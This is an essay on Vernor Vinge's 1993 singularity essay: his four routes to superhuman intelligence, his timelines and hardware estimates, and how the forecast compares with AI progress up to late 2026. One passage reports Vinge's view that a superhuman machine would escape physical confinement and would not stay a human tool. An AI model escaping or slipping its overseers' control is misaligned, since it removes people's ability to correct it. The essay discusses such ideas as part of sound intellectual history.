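# Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay and its four routes to superhuman intelligence

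## Vinge, his essay and the list of four routes

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, best known outside fiction for the idea of the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he argued that people would have the technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He named four routes to this intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. From about 2000, other authors developed AI risk writing, a literature on how advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. It focused on Vinge's first route and gave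 little attention to the other three.

Vinge earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971, then taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked him in *Vernor Vinge* (2003) whether the singularity owed more to the fiction or to the mathematics, he could not say, but he denied that being a mathematician specially qualified him to reach such conclusions.

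### Amplified minds in the early fiction

Vinge approached superhuman intelligence first through enhanced minds and only later through thinking machines. He wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it in March 1966. Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. Researchers have raised him to human intelligence by surgery, and his brain has a wireless link to an enormous database. Norman accidentally gets into the United States government's main files. He uses what he finds there to escape, and then to identify, from scattered facts, Soviet spies living in the nearby town. His pursuers catch him as he nears the limit of the link's range. The story combines two of the routes in the 1993 essay, since Norman's intelligence comes from surgery and his knowledge from the computer.

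It was the first story Vinge sold in the United States. He told Blaschke that its ending touched on how radically things might change, though he did not yet have the word "singularity". He did not claim to have invented the theme. In a later reading list he named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest story he knew of in which intelligence is amplified by linking a brain to a computer.

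The natural sequel would have replaced the chimpanzee with a human. In a much-repeated anecdote, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The anecdote rests on the recollection of Vinge himself, whose *Collected Stories* (2001) include his comments on the early work. In his account, he had tried to sell Campbell a story about an amplified human, which goes a little further than proposing one. Campbell's objection was to the writing, since an author cannot portray from the inside a mind much cleverer than his own. Vinge had run into the same difficulty. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) quotes him as saying that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He seems to have first reached the idea that the future becomes unknowable past a certain point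 by thinking about an improved human.

In his novels, Vinge kept to enhanced and combined minds. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* lists uploaded consciousness in *True Names* (1981), cooperation between people and machines in *The Peace War* (1984), group consciousness in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), and virally altered brain chemistry in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). The group minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep* belong to the Tines, doglike animals that think as packs. Vinge published that book the year before he gave the NASA talk.

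### From the *Omni* column to the reprint

Vinge first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several science-fiction writers were also on the panel, he recalled in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge* (2012). He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In it he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting break in history to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. He called the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes it in the entry *Singularity*, and the dictionary's editors have found no earlier use of the word in this sense.

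In the column, Vinge held that nobody could yet predict the technical process and that it was "not important", as Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*. Ten years later, he had a list of possible processes and was using it as evidence.

Vinge presented the longer essay at the VISION-21 symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's *Vision 21* gives the symposium's purpose as stimulating interdisciplinary thinking for the exploration and development of space over the next thousand years. That record places the event at the research center, while the title page of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21*, gives Westlake, Ohio. The other keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger. Although the symposium looked a thousand years ahead, Vinge told the audience that the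 human era had perhaps thirty years left, and that even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to whatever came after it.

Most readers have met the essay in one of three forms. The first is the conference text. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a shorter version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), in its Winter 1993 issue. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the essay as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), with comments that Vinge had added in 2003. In one comment he introduced the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", which later authors often use. He defined a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff as one that takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Later authors use the terms more loosely, with hours or days for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one.

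### What Vinge meant by the singularity, and when he expected it

In Vinge's definition, the singularity comes when technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which makes existing models of the future stop working. He calls it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had found the word in a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam remembered him speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge's own definition requires superhuman intelligence because he thought that fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

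Vinge argued that progress would run away once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, because that intelligence could produce still greater intelligence in less time, and so on. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He also drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, over generations, whereas people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals.

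This definition leaves open what the new mind is made of. A person with an altered brain would qualify if intelligent enough, and so would a network of people and machines.

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Counted from the workshop, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. Some participants thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, but others suspected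 that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

"Surprised" is a fairly soft word, and Vinge put no probability on the range. In his 2003 comments, he said it was still reasonable. At the end of 2026, four years of it remain.

### The four routes

The list takes up only a few lines near the start of the essay. Vinge did not name the routes, so the names below are just for convenience.

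- The computer route is superhuman intelligence in a machine, without human parts. Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He noted that the controversy of his day was about whether a machine could equal a human being, and added that if it could, there was little doubt that more intelligent ones would follow shortly.
- The network route is superhuman intelligence in a large computer network together with the people who use it. The whole might "wake up" as one superhumanly intelligent entity.
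- The interface route is superhuman intelligence in a person closely linked to a computer. Interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably consider their users superhumanly intelligent.
- The biological route is superhuman intelligence through changes to the human brain or genome. Vinge's wording is broader and vaguer: biological science may find ways to improve on the natural human intellect.

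The four entries make claims of different kinds. Vinge wrote of only computers and networks waking up, which is an event. Interfaces get closer by degrees, so an observer would have to judge when the user could rightly be called superhuman. The biological entry mentions only improving the human intellect, not superhuman intelligence, so a modest improvement would satisfy its wording without bringing on a singularity. Someone checking the list against events would therefore know roughly what to look for on the computer route, but would be much less sure what counts as success on the others.

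Some of the wording also changed between versions. The conference text puts the network's users in brackets, "(and their associated users)", and has the network wake up as a single entity. The magazine version drops the brackets and uses the plural "entities". The reprint restores the brackets but keeps the plural. These edits are too small to support much interpretation and may be a copy editor's work, but they do show that the text was not settled on how many minds a network might produce.

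Later in the essay, Vinge grouped computer networks and human-computer interfaces as Intelligence Amplification (IA), in contrast to AI. His IA excludes biology, although many later writers also use the term for biological means such as drugs and genetic selection. He gave the biological route one line in the list and did not discuss it separately. He did propose experiments on animal embryos in the part about amplification, but these were meant to let a developing brain grow together with a computer link, so they belong to the interface route.

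Amplification, by contrast, gets a long section that lists research projects. Vinge introduced it as a correction to the habit of thinking only of machines. When people speak of creating superhumanly intelligent beings, he wrote, "they are usually imagining an AI project". The habit was thus already present in 1993, before there was much writing on AI risk. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University has preserved in part, Vinge himself summed up the idea without mentioning networks, interfaces or biology. He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines that are smarter.

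### Several routes as a reason for confidence

Vinge also used the list to support his forecast. He wrote in a parenthesis that the fact that science may achieve the breakthrough by several means is "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". One route could fail without preventing the event, because the runaway would start from whichever kind of superhuman mind came first. Fisher and Severini find three supports for the forecast in the essay: accelerating progress, the intelligence explosion, and a competition for advantage so strong that no government could stop it. The list of routes is a separate support, since it would add to the odds even without that competition.

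How much it adds depends on the numbers and on how far the routes share their obstacles. Vinge gave no figures, so the following ones are purely illustrative. Suppose that by some date the computer route has a 30 per cent chance of success, the network route 20 per cent, and the interface and biological routes 10 per cent each. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances of failure:

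0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.45

The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 55 per cent, against 30 for the best single route.

Independence is too generous, as the essay itself makes clear. Directly under the list Vinge wrote that the computer, network and interface routes "depend in large part on" improvements in computer hardware. (In the magazine version they simply "depend on" them.) Suppose, then, that none of these routes can succeed unless hardware keeps improving, that this has a 70 per cent chance, and that the routes are otherwise independent. To keep each route's overall chance where it was, divide it by 0.70. Given continued progress, the computer route now has a chance of about 43 per cent, the network route 29 and the interface route 14. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, given that progress, is

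1 − (0.57 × 0.71 × 0.86) ≈ 0.65

and multiplying by 0.70 for the progress itself leaves about 46 per cent. Adding biology, still independent at 10 per cent, brings the total to about 51.

In 2003 Vinge added that the biological route also depends indirectly on computer hardware. If it too fails whenever hardware stalls, the figure drops to about 49 per cent. The drop from 55 to 49 is small because continued hardware progress was already likely. If that progress were only 40 per cent likely, the version with biology independent would give about 43 per cent instead of 51. If the other routes could succeed only where the computer route did, the figure would be 30 per cent, the same as for the computer route alone.

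Vinge's description of a future without a singularity involves such a shared failure. Hardware performance levels off because engineers cannot automate the design work needed for further gains, and superhuman intelligence never emerges. In the 2003 comments, Vinge added what he by then thought was the strongest argument against the singularity, that programmers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into anything superhuman. This would hinder the computer route most, but networks and interfaces depend on software too. Vinge also expected advances in AI to be useful in amplification, and vice versa, so success on one route would raise the chances of the others. Such links make the routes more likely to succeed or fail together. If each route's own chance of success is held fixed, this lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

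The argument therefore holds up, but in a weaker form than the list alone suggests. It supports confidence that superhuman intelligence will arrive, but gives little indication of the route. Vinge seems to have been comfortable with that. He told Blaschke that his weighting of the possible technologies had changed since the early 1980s, while the basic idea had not. The route still matters to anyone trying to prepare. With the independent figures above, the computer route fails in about 45 per cent of the cases in which at least one route succeeds. The calculation also ignores the order of events, and if the runaway is as fast as Vinge expected, the first route to succeed may determine what happens to the others.

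## The computer that wakes up

For the computer route, Vinge expected hardware to reach the power of a human brain first. Programmers would then spend some time failing to make good use of it, until one of their attempts worked, perhaps to their own surprise. He made this case in a few paragraphs of the 1993 essay and kept returning to it in later talks, often to ask what people would see along the way if he was wrong.

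### Hardware first, software later

Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level intelligence from a machine with less computing power than a brain. He considered it possible but far-fetched that a program on weaker hardware could match a person in everything but speed. He thought it much more likely that developing the software would take many false starts and a lot of experimenting, in which case the first self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

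This delay makes his dates somewhat harder to meet. Most participants in the 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range ends in 2030, so his forecast needed the hardware to come fairly early to leave time for the software.

An optimistic minority at the workshop estimated that the brain was at most a thousand times as powerful as a computer, while a pessimistic minority put the figure at up to ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, the smaller gap would close in about fifteen years and the larger one in about fifty. By the pessimists' estimate, computers would match the brain in the 2040s, even if hardware progress never slowed.

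The largest computers of 1992 performed between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per second. That puts the brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the optimists and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for the pessimists. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later studied the same question for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulting more than thirty experts. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compares several kinds of estimate. One adds up the computing needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform its tasks. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less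 than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative. The optimists' estimate is near the bottom of his plausible range, while the pessimists' is above it, near the limit of what he thought likely.

The fastest computer on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is the Chinese machine LineShine. TOP500 (2026) lists its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

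| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | LineShine in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minority, 1992 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 22,000 to 220,000 times faster |
| Carlsmith's "probably enough" | 10¹⁵ | 2,200 times faster |
| Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 22 times faster |
| Pessimistic minority, 1992 | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 45 to 450 times slower |

Computers had passed 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2010. That year, Vinge told an AI conference that petaflop machines, which run at about that speed, kept the hardware on Moravec's schedule (Vinge 2010). If Carlsmith's figure is right, hardware matched the brain early in Vinge's range and well within the range given by the majority of the workshop.

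The software took longer, as Vinge had expected, partly because producing it takes far more computing than running it. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities by training on large amounts of data. Carlsmith cites an image classifier whose training took about a billion times as much computation as it uses to label one picture. A machine just powerful enough to run a human-level program may therefore be far too weak to create one. Vinge (2005) came close to this point in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he suggested that programming might become a matter of training and teaching, and that the resulting programs would waste far more computing power than the worst programs of the day.

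### An accidental success

Vinge thought that the researchers responsible might not see the event coming. In the essay he imagined one of them protesting that their earlier models had all been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He held to this view for years. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) had shortened his hard takeoff to perhaps less than a hundred hours, without obvious warning signs, and he listed an innocent experiment among its possible causes. According to Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a 2007 talk, Vinge expected AIs to pass humans "with shocking suddenness". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which a research group works through variants of its theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within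 hours.

In 2008 Vinge gave two reasons for thinking such speed possible. One was the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other was the rise of humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. Neither reason is very strong. The worm was a finished program that copied itself onto machines already connected to the network, so it shows how fast software can spread but very little about how fast software can improve. The rise of humans is better evidence that a change can be large than that it can be fast, since early humans took many thousands of years over it.

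The late arrival of the software is a better reason, though Vinge did not put it that way. Suppose a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and appears when one machine can perform 2 × 10¹⁸. Its makers could run about two thousand copies on that machine at once or, if the work divides well, fewer copies at a higher speed. The longer the false starts went on, the more spare computing power they would have when the program finally worked.

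### Signs that it was not going to happen

Vinge was unusually willing to say what would count against him. In 1993 he dated the levelling-off of hardware that would mark a failed singularity to the early 2000s, and he added that people would probably regard the result as a golden age, with superb audio and video and nothing that ever woke up. Later he worried more about software. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge put the worry in the form of a joke law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware:

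S = k log H

where H is the effectiveness of the hardware, S that of the best software it can support, and k a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount to S, so hardware that improves exponentially yields software that improves only at a steady pace. He admitted that the law was "a bungle" as stated, because he had not said how anyone would measure the effectiveness of software.

He also offered a sign that people could check without a measure. If programmers kept building large systems by ordinary deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. He answered the objection that nobody would trust an unpredictable system with human lives by saying that people had long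 trusted animals with them, and cited Lassie. This sign now favours his prediction. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, a design loosely modelled on the brain, and nobody programs their abilities line by line.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives the fullest account of failure. In a scenario Vinge called the Age of Failed Dreams, larger and larger software projects collapse, customers lose interest in powerful hardware they cannot use, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then ends without reaching a physical limit. Vinge pictured the nerds of 2040 in old-folks homes, asking where the singularity was.

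The supercomputer rankings do show a slowdown. The speed of the fastest listed machine rose a few hundredfold between 2010 and 2020, when the Japanese computer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but it has risen only about fivefold in the six years since. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the lowest turnover since the ranking began. The cause is nearly the opposite of the one Vinge feared. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) points out that AI data centres are taking the new hardware. Manufacturers have plenty of customers, and those building traditional supercomputers have to wait.

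### Why nobody could ban it or keep it as a tool

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Research would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. In 1998 he imagined two states racing to build military superintelligence while spying on each other with better and better technology. In the final hours both take enormous chances, and he wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

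This is a good argument against a ban that binds only some of the competitors. It is weaker against an agreement that binds all of them and lets each check on the others, a possibility Vinge did not consider. He knew that claims of inevitability can persuade for the wrong reasons. In 1998, replying to an enthusiast who thought the singularity both good and close to inevitable, he remarked that many successful ideologies had benefited from making both claims about themselves, whether or not the claims were true.

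Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested keeping superhuman machines safe through physical confinement or built-in rules. Vinge thought confinement would fail because a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually escape.

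He took the rules more seriously, and called the idea of a willing servant with a thousand times human ability a wonderful dream. The best-known rules are the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people. Vinge's objection was again about competition. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them. A company or army that used the restricted machine would fall behind a rival with an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

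That argument depends on two assumptions that Vinge did little to support. The first is that safety always reduces ability, particularly the kind buyers want. The second is that buyers value ability above reliability, although a firm might well pay more for a machine that follows instructions than for a cleverer one that ignores them. Where both assumptions hold, the pressure he described is real.

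The argument about competition is also in tension with the argument about control. People race to build the machine because the winner gains an advantage, but that advantage won't last if the machine cannot remain anyone's tool. Perhaps the competitors misjudge what they would gain. Vinge wrote of *every* advance in automation, which suggests another explanation. Each advance before the last one does benefit whoever makes it, and nobody can be sure which one is the last.

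Vinge thought the world after superhuman intelligence could be "pretty bad". He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening possibility, given the various ways people treat animals. In response he could offer only a principle he remembered from I. J. Good, which was to treat your inferiors as you would wish your superiors to treat you. He liked it, but admitted that the payoff from following it was hard to state and that most of his friends did not believe in it.

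### The fast dog

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. The kind people have in mind affects how they picture life under a superhuman intelligence, and Vinge thought that most people wrongly pictured the weak kind.

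As an illustration, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the factor he used elsewhere in the essay, those thousand years would take about nine hours. Even with all that time to think, the dog would presumably not learn algebra. Vinge added in brackets that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might change the result.

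The example shows that speed does not make up for a missing capacity, but it leaves open whether humans lack such a capacity. People use language, writing and mathematics to work through ideas that no one could hold in mind at once. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Vinge that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge had no decisive reply. In 1998 he said his intuition was still on the other side, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible.

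Vinge had a further reason to think that speed was not enough. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, three weeks is more than 50,000 years of experience, and he believed that a mind that stays at the same capacity turns into something like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To last, it would have to grow, and then it would gradually stop being the mind it was. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*). The dye turns the water in a bathtub quite blue, and some of the blue remains in a swimming pool, but as the mind keeps growing, it is eventually like tipping the thimble into the Atlantic.

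### Selves that merge and divide

Vinge believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. The minds he described have no fixed boundaries. He wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler agents, none of them intelligent alone. In Vinge's version, some parts could be very competent, and might include self-aware programs of about human ability doing routine work inside a larger mind.

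Vinge expected superhuman entities to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allow. He asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He considered these essential features of strong superhumanity.

The parts of one brain exchange far more information each second than two people do by talking, so it is easy to say where one person ends and the next begins. If two minds could exchange thoughts as fast as the halves of one brain do, there would be little basis for treating them as separate. Vinge suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. He also thought that the ordinary frame of good and evil would not fit the era after the singularity, because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds with narrow links between them.

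Three years later, Vinge (1996) put the idea in biological terms in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for a British science-fiction convention. It starts from the common picture of evolution as a fight to the death and offers two other models. The first is bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another, even between very different types. Losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions, so bacteria together resemble a library about four billion years old. The second is the business corporation. Corporations compete mainly in knowledge, and when one fails, few of its people die and much of what they knew carries on elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, corporations can also grow, shrink, and contain one another.

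Vinge described a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Some nodes have a recognisable identity for a time because only slow links connect them to the rest, but these separations and identities keep changing. Very large minds form to work on extremely complex problems. They may then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no bigger than a human mind, for tasks that require mobility or have to be done with poor communications. Those that lose in competition continue to take part. He thought such a world frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but not necessarily cruel.

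This picture, though attractive, doesn't explain why a powerful mind would share with a weak one. Low barriers between selves only make sharing possible. Bacteria share genes, but they also poison and eat each other, as Vinge acknowledged, and corporations keep secrets. People with slow brains and no fast link to the system would be left out in any case.

In 1998, Vinge suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. This part would be something like a person, making decisions based on what it received from an inner society far more complicated than anyone's. To outsiders, the mind might seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He saw this as an extension of the human case, since people are also aware of only a small part of what goes on in their minds.

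By 2010 Vinge was comparing the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal life appeared about half a billion years ago. He now wondered whether all the possible kinds of mind would get a chance to develop, or whether the "first-movers" would block the rest.

### One agent with one utility function

Much later writing on superintelligence uses a different picture, the single-agent picture, in which the first superintelligence is one unified decision-maker with stable goals. Decision theory supplies an exact version. Let A be the set of actions open to an agent and O the set of possible outcomes. The agent's beliefs give a probability P(o | a) that action a leads to outcome o, and its utility function u assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers. The agent then chooses

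a* = argmax_{a ∈ A} Σ_{o ∈ O} P(o | a) u(o)

For each action, the agent multiplies the utility (u) of each outcome by its probability (P) and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The agent is unified if one P and one u govern all of its parts, and stable if u stays the same while P changes with the evidence.

The definition has some mathematical support. In the 1940s, John von Neumann, whom Vinge cited as an earlier user of the word "singularity", and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of such a function. One of these conditions is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. There is also an argument for stability. An agent considering whether to replace u with another function will judge the consequences by u,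 and by that standard the replacement usually looks like a mistake.

A mind that merges and divides may not fit this definition. Suppose mind A is indifferent between plans X and Y. Mind B values X at 1 and Y at 0, and mind C does the reverse. A merged mind adds up the utilities of its members. With Y in place, A merges with B, and the combined mind gives up 0.1 units of utility to switch to X. Then A leaves B and merges with C, and the new mind gives up another 0.1 to switch back to Y. A has taken part in both decisions, and the only result is a loss of 0.2. No single fixed utility function can justify both switches, since one requires X to be worth at least 0.1 more than Y, and the other requires the opposite.

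The contrast with Vinge is only partial, however, because the definition allows an agent to have any number of parts in any location. If A, B and C all had the same utility function, they could merge and split as often as they liked and still count as one agent, as could a billion nodes. Vinge wrote about changing identities and boundaries but hardly at all about whether goals would change with them. His human-like mind at the top of an inner society could also satisfy the definition, if that mind has steady preferences and the parts below carry out its decisions. The single-agent picture requires one stable set of goals, and Vinge's account of merging minds leaves open whether there would be one.

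### The forecast against AI in December 2026

The essay's thirty-year period ended in March 2023, although Vinge's looser range runs to 2030. His later descriptions of superhuman intelligence also set a considerably stricter standard than the 1993 wording. In talks in 2007 and 2010, he spoke of creatures that surpass humans in *every* intellectual and creative dimension.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the ability of AI systems with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady climb, while the computing power behind AI has grown exponentially, looks rather like Murphy's Counterpoint.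 But the points are an artificial unit, and one more of them may represent a large gain in what a model can do, a difficulty Vinge had admitted in his law. A runaway should make the trend line bend upward. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but one model is not enough to establish a bend. The record also looks unlike the awakening Vinge imagined, since no single experiment turned a catatonic model into a brilliant one.

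AI's results in mathematics are superhuman. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

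The computer route requires superhuman intelligence without human parts, and the cases differ on this point. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A clearer case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the core of its refutation with no human input. OpenAI's system had also refuted the hypothesis.

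Nothing published so far requires strong superhumanity. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a hundred years of continuous effort in less than four days, which is what weak superhumanity would look like. The proofs also remain within human reach. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's, which would be unlikely if the gap were like that between dogs and humans. However, human mathematicians had spent far more than a hundred years of combined effort on some of these problems without success, so speed alone may not fully explain the results.

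The results also do not amount to superiority in every dimension. They come from a field in which people can state a goal exactly and a computer can check whether it has been reached. Vinge once suggested, almost in passing, that any such goal might be attainable after the singularity, though he granted that some would remain out of reach. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, estimates that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts therefore cover about 9 per cent of the problems, which is extraordinary by the standards of any human mathematician but far short of all of them. Whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science, is still unresolved.

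Other parts of the forecast are further from coming true. AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, which is how Vinge's runaway would begin. But the human era has not ended, and people still decide which models to train and when to release them.

Whether a machine is "awake" is harder to judge. Vinge put the word in quotation marks and proposed no test for it, but he also wrote of self-aware machines, so he meant more than skill. The results in mathematics are not evidence either way, because a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid. In 1998 Vinge counted creativity among the things that human minds do largely without awareness, and he found it amusing that people also cite it as what sets them apart from machines. On that view, a machine could be highly creative and never wake up. It would not meet his description of the computer route, which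 requires a machine to be both awake and superhumanly intelligent, but it could still bring on the singularity, which by his definition requires only the intelligence.

The Navier–Stokes agents do resemble one feature of the 1996 essay, the large mind that forms to work on a single hard problem. By Vinge's bandwidth test, whether they were ever one mind depends on how they were connected. Agents that only send each other written messages have links about as narrow as those between people, so ten thousand of them would still be separate minds.

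## Networks that wake up with their users

Vinge thought the network route might bring on the singularity before any of the others. One of the projects he suggested for intelligence amplification was to use the worldwide internet as a combined tool of people and machines. In 1993, when the World Wide Web was about two years old, he wrote that progress on this was "proceeding the fastest". He believed people vastly underestimated the power of even the existing internet.

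### Usenet and the rules of order

Vinge listed four things that were increasing: connectivity, bandwidth, the size of archives and the speed of computers. He did not explain how they would produce thought, but each has a fairly clear part in solving a problem. Connectivity determines how many people someone with a problem can reach, and bandwidth determines how much they can tell each other. Archives preserve what others worked out years ago, and fast computers search them. As all four grow, it takes less and less time to find the person or record needed to solve a problem.

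His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups older than the web. An administrator could describe an obscure computer fault there, and a stranger who had met it before might post the answer for everyone to read. Vinge called this a "group mind" and thought that without it the computer systems of the day would "break under the weight of their own complexity". This was one experienced user's passing impression, and he did not compare sites with and without Usenet. The claim is still plausible. The administrators got better answers than most could have found alone, although each was only trying to fix a particular machine.

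More connections do not help much by themselves. A thousand people form about half a million pairs and a million people about 500 billion, but each person can still read only so many messages a day, so something has to decide who sees what. For small teams using groupware, software for working together over a local network, Vinge suggested that designers treat the team as a "combination organism" and invent "Rules of Order" for it, like the handbooks committees use to run meetings. Such rules could hold the group's attention better than an ordinary meeting does, and draw on each member's expertise while keeping egos out of it. He meant this for teams with a job to do, and warned that in a political meeting the automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

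The warning applies to more than meetings. A team of engineers usually knows what counts as success, so its software can direct everyone's effort towards it. The users of a worldwide network have no such shared goal, so any rules that direct their attention will inevitably favour some of their aims over others.

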